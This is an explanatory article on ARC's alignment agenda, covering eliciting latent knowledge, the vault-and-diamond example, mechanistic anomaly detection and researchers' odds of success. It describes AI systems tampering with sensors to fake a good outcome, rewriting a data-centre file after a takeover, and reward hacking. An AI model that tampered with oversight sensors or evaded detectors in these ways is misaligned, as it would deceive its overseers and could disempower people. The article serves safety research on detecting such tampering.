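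An irreducible counterexample would show that existing methods can't scale forever, but not when they would stop working. Christiano thinks developers might be able to manage these problems for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems. That leaves room for a hope, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to people who are optimistic about alignment, that developers could train only weaker systems, whose work people can break into understandable pieces, and use those systems to find a better method.

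### Making tampering harder than the task

If no algorithm can detect tampering inside the predictor, developers could try to make tampering harder than doing the job honestly. The Alignment Research Center post suggests installing many different sensors and having researchers look for ways to defeat them. Christiano points out that it would be strange today for a human rebellion to succeed without leaving any trace.

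AI systems could help to design and test the sensors, so the defenders wouldn't have to rely on human ability alone. The contest would be between AIs that plan with opaque predictors and all other AIs. The defenders would only have to judge whether a particular set of recorded actions and observations might be the result of tampering, not build a sensor that reliably detects a rebellion. They could also reject anything that was unnecessarily odd.

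One reader proposed hiding a tag with a cryptographic secret inside the diamond. A laser would repeatedly send the tag challenges that it could answer only with the secret, and a high-speed camera would record the replies. A thief could fake the footage only by extracting the secret, or redirecting the signals to and from the tag, between two frames. This would make the theft much harder, but the reader wasn't sure the idea could protect anything more complicated than a diamond in a vault.

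The main weakness of better sensors is that a predictor may learn the wrong idea of what a sensor reading is. Developers might think of it as the light that reaches the camera, while the predictor forecasts whatever number ends up in a file in a data centre. The two always match in training. But an AI that took over the data centre could rewrite the file, and protecting the camera wouldn't prevent that. Christiano expects real cases to involve even deeper ambiguities and would prefer a method that doesn't require people to anticipate them all.

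An experiment to check the sensors fails if the AI has also tampered with the equipment that runs and records it. In discussing earlier ELK proposals, the Alignment Research Center considers using the same sensors and controls that the AI needs for its own work, so that disabling them would also hinder the AI. This would offer less protection if the AI no longer needed them, for example because it had already handed the job to another machine.

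Christiano also dislikes the world this approach would create. Only the defenders' greater physical power would stop the most capable systems from tampering, and a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues had similarly objected to a future in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

### Catching an AI that tries to tamper

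One of ARC's ideas is to make sensors too robust to fool *by accident*, then look for deliberate tampering. This approach separates the predictor, which forecasts the result of a plan, from the proposer, which comes up with plans. Even if the predictor obscures the difference between tampering and success, the proposer might have to represent it.

For example, suppose one random plan in 10²⁰ would fool the sensors. An AI that tried a billion random plans would have only about a one in 100 billion chance of finding one that did. An AI that regularly found such plans would have to be doing something to make them more likely.

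But a useful proposer doesn't choose plans at random. Any system that suggests sensible, coordinated actions is more likely than chance to succeed both at the task and at tampering. The sensors would therefore have to be robust enough that general competence alone couldn't fool them. Developers would then need an efficient way to tell whether the proposer was aiming to tamper or to do the intended task.

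This last step is the main weakness. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the two mechanisms, a proposer might also be able to produce successful plans without distinguishing them. It could have learned which kinds of plan lead to good footage but not why. Christiano doesn't think this follows automatically, and he notes that the primality example can't easily be turned into an example of such a proposer. The approach might therefore survive a counterexample that concerns only predictors. To defeat it too, the breaker would have to describe a proposer that often finds ways to tamper but contains no usable sign that it is looking for them.

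### Limiting the guarantee to what the AI knows

Another response is to promise safety only when the AI knows what is going on. Christiano describes three tasks in the Alignment Research Center post. Researchers would have to define "knowledge" so that the dangerous systems count as knowing they are disempowering people. They would also need an algorithm that catches any tampering the AI knows about, and a way to check that a particular AI understands its situation well enough for the guarantee to apply.

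Researchers might do this check by looking for a detailed model of how people and cameras work. They might instead define knowledge partly as the ability to answer certain questions, including honest questions about the world, and keep measuring how hard those questions are for the AI. If the answers became hard to get, developers would know that the guarantee might soon stop applying.

Christiano calls this a vague catch-all, and nobody has the definition it needs. A definition that was too demanding would classify dangerous systems as ignorant, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them. One that was too loose would require the detector to find information that the AI can't use. Even with a good definition, developers would need another plan for any AI that failed the check, and a strong reason not to use that AI in the meantime.

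### Is it misalignment if the AI doesn't know?

The predictor in this counterexample may not know, in any ordinary sense, whether it is forecasting a real diamond or a fake picture. If so, it would be unable to answer honestly. One could therefore say that the AI has made a mistake and isn't misaligned. The reader who called the Fermat example a problem of capability held a similar view.

The rules of ELK partly support this view, because the breaker's story counts only if the model knows better. Christiano and colleagues list as one sign of knowledge that some feature of the model's calculations reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's performance. In the vault example, part of the predictor would track whether the diamond is there, making its forecasts more accurate. If no efficient algorithm can tell a real diamond from a fake one, it is hard to argue that the predictor has such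 a feature.

The paper says that these signs aren't necessary for knowledge, so their absence doesn't settle the matter. But it does mean that someone could solve ELK as ARC defined it, with the reporter telling the vault's owner everything the predictor knew, and the owner could still lose the diamond.

Christiano refuses to exclude an AI that tampers without knowing it from alignment failures as long as "knowledge" is so vague, because people could then explain away any failure. With a clear definition, he would accept that some failures don't count. For example, he wouldn't call it an alignment failure if his AI started a nuclear war in the same way an equally competent person might have. But such an AI would still be making creative and effective plans that disempower humanity if it tampered without knowing it, and he thinks people should try to prevent that whatever they call it.

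His position is the safer one for choosing what to work on. The predictor in this case already forecasts the footage correctly, so training it to predict better would give it no particular reason to learn the difference between a diamond and a picture of one. Calling the failure a lack of capability hides this problem, because it suggests that ordinary progress will fix it. The objection is stronger as a point about what ELK can achieve, since a method for getting a model to report what it knows hasn't failed if the model doesn't know the answer.

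### What the other counterexamples would destroy

ARC would lose a great deal under any of the other kinds of counterexample, but the damage to other alignment methods would probably be smaller:

| Counterexample | Effect on ARC's methods | Effect on other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and success share a mechanism | MAD can't flag the tampering, but ARC can still try to estimate how often a network gives a particular output | An honest reporter might still exist if the predictor knows about the tampering |
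| A behaviour has no explanation | Neither MAD nor estimates based on a network's structure can work in every case | Interpretability has a limit, but training an honest reporter and debate don't need explanations in ARC's sense |
| Finding the explanation costs too much | Both methods may work but be uncompetitive | Cheaper methods are unaffected |

The consequences of a shared mechanism depend on what the predictor knows. If it knows that the picture is fake, but every explanation of its normal forecasts also covers its forecast of this picture, then Christiano's claim about explanations and knowledge is false. It might still be possible to train a reporter to give the right answer. If the predictor forecasts only that some hired agents will get good footage, without working out how, then neither a reporter nor interpretability can recover that detail, so people would have to supervise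 the agents or protect the sensors.

ARC's work on estimating outputs would still be valid if two causes of the same output shared a mechanism, because it doesn't require separating them. In ARC's overview, Winer suggests dividing these estimation problems among academics who specialise in different kinds of function. The results would help predict any failure that people can define and recognise, but they wouldn't identify a fake diamond that passes every test.

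A behaviour without an explanation would be worse for this work, since the estimates rely on finding structure. ARC would then have to show that such behaviours don't occur in trained networks, or accept a method that sometimes fails. Researchers who use debate or reward modelling could carry on much as before, although they would lose ARC's work as a possible backup.

If explanations exist but are too expensive, developers might still use them for small models, or pay the extra cost for the most dangerous ones. Debate faces a similar problem when opaque planners are more effective. In both cases a safe method might exist, but its use would depend on whether developers could stop their competitors from choosing a cheaper or more effective alternative.

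## What has ARC said would make it give up?

ARC does not appear to have published any single rule for when it would stop. Its researchers have said, at different times, what would count against one of four things: a particular proposal, MAD, the search for explanations, or the whole attempt to align AI in the worst case. Only the proposals have a clear test, since one plausible failure story is enough to defeat any of them. For the rest, there are mostly personal estimates of success. These seem to fall over the years, but each is about something different:

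| Year | Who | Estimate | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano | 25–50% | Finding a strategy that nobody can break with a plausible failure story |
| 2022 | Christiano | about 20% | Distinct mechanisms always being distinguishable, in a form that rules out tampering |
| 2023 | Xu | 1 in 7 | Everything working roughly as ARC expects within about five years |
| 2025 | ARC's researchers, according to Matolcsi | usually 10–20% | The ambitious plans succeeding |
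| 2025 | Matolcsi | about 0% | The same |
| 2026 | Christiano | about 10% | ARC reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete |

### A second way to win

In 2021, Christiano thought his chances of success were good enough to justify the risk, though he said feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about working this way. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter.

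If he couldn't find any more algorithms to try, he planned to combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He called this a second "victory condition" because the account could show what the fundamental difficulty is and what any working method would have to assume about the world.

This seems to be the closest anyone at ARC has come to describing how the search for worst-case alignment might end, but it isn't a rule for when to stop. If alignment is impossible without a certain assumption, the natural next step is to make the assumption and carry on. Difficulty alone wouldn't have stopped Christiano either. He accepted that the problem could be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, and thought it would be worth working on even then. Research on P versus NP has at least shown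 why that question is so hard to settle.

To check his progress, he kept asking whether each intermediate problem still felt as if it should obviously be solvable. He said this hadn't yet led him into a dead end, but another researcher could ask the same question and get a different answer.

### What would be fatal for MAD

In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano wrote that ARC's "plan A" was to show that an efficient algorithm can tell any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart. He wrote that if some mechanisms can't be distinguished, that would be a "fatal problem" for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

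He thought plan A would probably fail, but he considered a 20% chance of success high enough to make it a significant priority until he could rule it out. He didn't say that ruling it out would end ARC's work, and he had other ways to prevent tampering in mind.

Xu's one-in-seven estimate covers more than this, because every part of the plan has to work. When he spoke to Filan in mid-2023, he had been quoting the figure for some months, so he shortened its five-year period to about four and a half years, which end around the start of 2028. He thought the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing".

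He distinguished an easier version of MAD from a harder one. In the easier version, new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. If a model has behaved well on a million of these, the detector can flag every mechanism it hasn't seen before, and only about one harmless case in a million will set it off. In the harder version, the AI faces situations unlike any before, such as a meteor heading for Earth, and the detector must not block a creative defence. Xu would have been surprised if ARC solved only the easier version. If he is right, ARC is unlikely to have to decide whether to continue with only a partial solution.

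Xu thought the hardest step was defining heuristic arguments in a way that lets someone find them. A definition alone would be easy, because heuristic arguments could simply be defined as proofs, but the arguments also have to be short. He thought ARC was pretty unlikely to succeed at this step and then fail to do anything useful with the result.

Xu also described two kinds of counterexample ARC was looking for: a surprising fact with no short explanation, and a behaviour with two possible causes that nobody could efficiently tell apart. His closest example of the first kind was Fermat's last theorem for cubes, where the argument that corrects the initial estimate is essentially the full proof, which is long.

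ARC conjectures that an explanation need only be about as long as the fact it explains, and this case barely fits. Solutions should be so rare that people must check a great many numbers before finding none is surprising, which leaves room for a longer explanation. Xu said it "almost didn't fit" and wasn't sure whether this was evidence for or against the conjecture.

### An awkward conjecture

ARC has said that it might lose faith in explanations if someone refuted its conjecture about random circuits. There it came closer than in its other statements to naming a result that would end its search for explanations, though without committing to give up.

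In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi mentions an older conjecture, the Hadamard conjecture, that could count against the same belief. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a small one. The conjecture is that such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it.

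Mathematicians have built Hadamard matrices with 20 rows and 20 columns, but a simple presumption of independence suggests that none should exist. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible grids of this size, and two random rows agree in exactly half of their places about 18% of the time. If the 190 pairs of rows were independent, we would expect about 10⁻²³ Hadamard matrices among these grids.

Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. He calls this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on. The conjecture is also a poor test of that agenda, because ARC could wait indefinitely for the missing explanation.

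Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He admits that his estimate of about 0% may sound overconfident. But he says the stakes are so high that if he raised it just to avoid seeming overconfident, he would talk himself into working at ARC. He thinks his former colleagues would also do something else with their careers if they were as pessimistic as he is. So in practice, part of ARC's stopping rule may be that its researchers leave when they no longer believe in the plan.

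Matolcsi also describes a way the plan could fail even if the mathematics worked. By the time ARC finishes its method, AI companies might only be training old base models further, so ARC would have missed the beginning of training. He believes ARC's position is that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model.

ARC announced his posts on its blog, and one of its researchers replied in the comments. In the researcher's personal opinion, the best case for ARC's work was that it might produce a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. The researcher considered MAD and the estimation of rare catastrophes important as a proof of concept, but "subject to revision", and thought ARC's top priority should be to find and test concrete points on which the disagreement depended.

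This would let ARC give up MAD and keep looking for explanations. Matolcsi asked what the framework would be good for if it couldn't handle facts that a model had learned from real data. The researcher could think of only one use, estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe would occur on formally defined inputs, and didn't find it especially compelling.

### The odds in 2026

In his 2026 overview for ARC, Winer lists MAD as optional and says that he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can explain it either, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic about it. Winer says he doesn't speak for the whole organisation. He thinks that MAD, if it worked, would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted.

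Winer would see continued failure on toy examples as a "huge red flag" for a different part of the agenda, the search for structure in a network. He doesn't say how long the failure would have to continue or what ARC should do about it.

Christiano gave his latest odds for the agenda as a whole in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding them for neural networks is tractable. The "most ambitious goals" to which he gives a 10% chance require ARC to do three things:

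1. Find explanations of trained models' behaviour automatically and efficiently.
2. Do this for models trained on real-world data too, by separating what there is to learn about the world from how the model's machinery works.
3. Use the explanations to make estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions that are out of reach for sampling.

MAD isn't on this list, so the 10% is not an estimate of ARC's chance of solving the vault problem. The goals also have a time limit. If superhuman AI arrives before ARC reaches them, that won't show that the explanations were too hard to find.

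Christiano thinks the work is worth doing even at these odds. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and that very few other options compete with this. By the same reasoning, ARC could become the wrong place to work if a better option appeared, even if nobody ever found a counterexample. Christiano told a reader that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that developers could push existing methods much harder. He thinks it fairly likely that an AI will take over because developers don't apply existing methods well enough, even though those methods could in principle have worked all the way to superhuman AI.

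He gave his firmest condition in another reply, where he said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. Suppose that explaining a small model takes as much compute as training it, but that the compute needed for explaining triples each time the compute needed for training doubles. After ten doublings, explaining the model would take about 58 times as much compute as training it. A method like that would be useless for the largest models, however well it worked on small ones.

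Christiano also says that ARC is now pursuing a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and that if the bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months, which would be some time in 2027. But he didn't say what ARC would have to see by then to conclude that the bet had failed.

### Has ARC narrowed its agenda?

ARC has narrowed what it plans to do with explanations, but now makes bolder claims about finding them. In late 2024, ARC said on its website that it was trying to formalise explanations so that it could identify when a new input might lead to anomalous behaviour. Detecting such inputs is the purpose of MAD, which Winer now calls optional.

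ARC has also postponed some of its mathematical ambitions. In 2023, Xu said that ARC wanted estimators for "literally all computational objects", including neural networks. By 2025, according to Matolcsi, ARC had set aside its attempt to create a formal language for all heuristic arguments and was concentrating on the parts most relevant to neural networks, though it hadn't given up on creating the full language eventually.

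The claims about explanations have since grown. Christiano says ARC believes a "bold conjecture" that, on every problem, estimates based on reasoning about the problem's structure should improve faster with more computing power than the best empirical method does.

ARC has also stopped accepting unexplained logical facts. Christiano wrote in his 2026 reply to Matolcsi that if ARC fails to explain a purely computational system, "we won't be able to throw up our hands" and say that the behaviour is just a regularity in the data.

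MAD lost its central place for a different reason. ARC couldn't turn the hope behind MAD into a precise conjecture, so it worked on problems that it could state precisely. Nobody had found the indistinguishable mechanisms that would have ruled MAD out, so it remains undefeated under the rules of the builder-breaker game.

Working on explanations first makes sense because MAD can't work without them. But the counterexamples that matter most for the vault would no longer lead ARC to stop most of its current work.

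Christiano denies that ARC is playing a "shell game" by leaving the problem of real-world data until later. He says ARC is working on the hard part first and could test his ideas about real data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. This is a reasonable defence of postponing work on real-world data, but it is less convincing for MAD, because nobody at ARC seems able to say how MAD would work even if they had the explanations.

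### Could ARC fail its own tests?

Christiano describes ARC's answers in 2026 as bolder, less ambiguous and more falsifiable than those of 2025, and he hopes this will help ARC succeed or fail faster. It does make some failures easier to see. He says ARC's idea of what it means to explain a network is precise enough to make it obvious that ARC hasn't yet explained the tiny networks in AlgZoo, and that explaining them would be a huge milestone.

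One reader replied that he had already done it. He said his program had calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights, and that the result, 0.953019, matched an estimate from random sampling to all six decimal places. His code is private, so outsiders can't check it. The match is suspiciously good, because he would have needed some 45 billion random samples to reduce the sampling error to about one in a million. It seems more likely that the program and the sampling used the same test cases, in which case the program may have counted the network's mistakes instead of deducing them.

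ARC could check a claim like this with its test on noisy copies of the network. Establishing that nobody will ever succeed is much harder, as Winer's example of counting prime factors shows. His estimate relies on the unproven assumption that knowing whether one number has an even or odd number of prime factors doesn't help predict the same for the next. Winer argues that if this assumption is false, some further argument would correct the estimate, and no single bad estimate could refute that claim.

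The condition about compute has the same weakness, because ARC can use it to decide when to drop a method but not when to stop looking for a better one. For example, ARC's first way of fitting polynomials to random networks was too slow, so it found a faster way. Any productive research group would do the same, but a group that was never going to succeed could also keep replacing its methods for years.

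ARC is also flexible about what counts as a heuristic argument. Filan asked Xu about causal abstraction, a rival approach that explains a network by matching it to a simpler model of causes and effects. Xu said he was tempted to reply that if it worked, ARC would just call it a heuristic argument and use it. He added that causal abstraction often doesn't meet ARC's requirements, such as not relying on measurements of how the network behaves. Adopting a rival's good idea is sensible, but if ARC can relabel the rival's success as its own, its general approach becomes harder to prove wrong.

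The conjecture that reasoning from structure can always match sampling is a better test, because anyone can measure an estimator's error and running time. But without a formal definition of "mechanistic", ARC would have to judge for itself whether the term covered an estimator that relied partly on sampling.

In practice, Christiano and his colleagues will have to decide when they have tried for long enough. They have some reason to continue, since one of them wrote on ARC's blog that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since the writer first interned there in 2022. Outsiders will be able to see whether ARC has explained the AlgZoo networks by late 2027. It will take longer to learn whether explanations help anyone distinguish a good world from one that only looks good. Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to, and expects that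 ARC won't be able to test its ideas about this for years.
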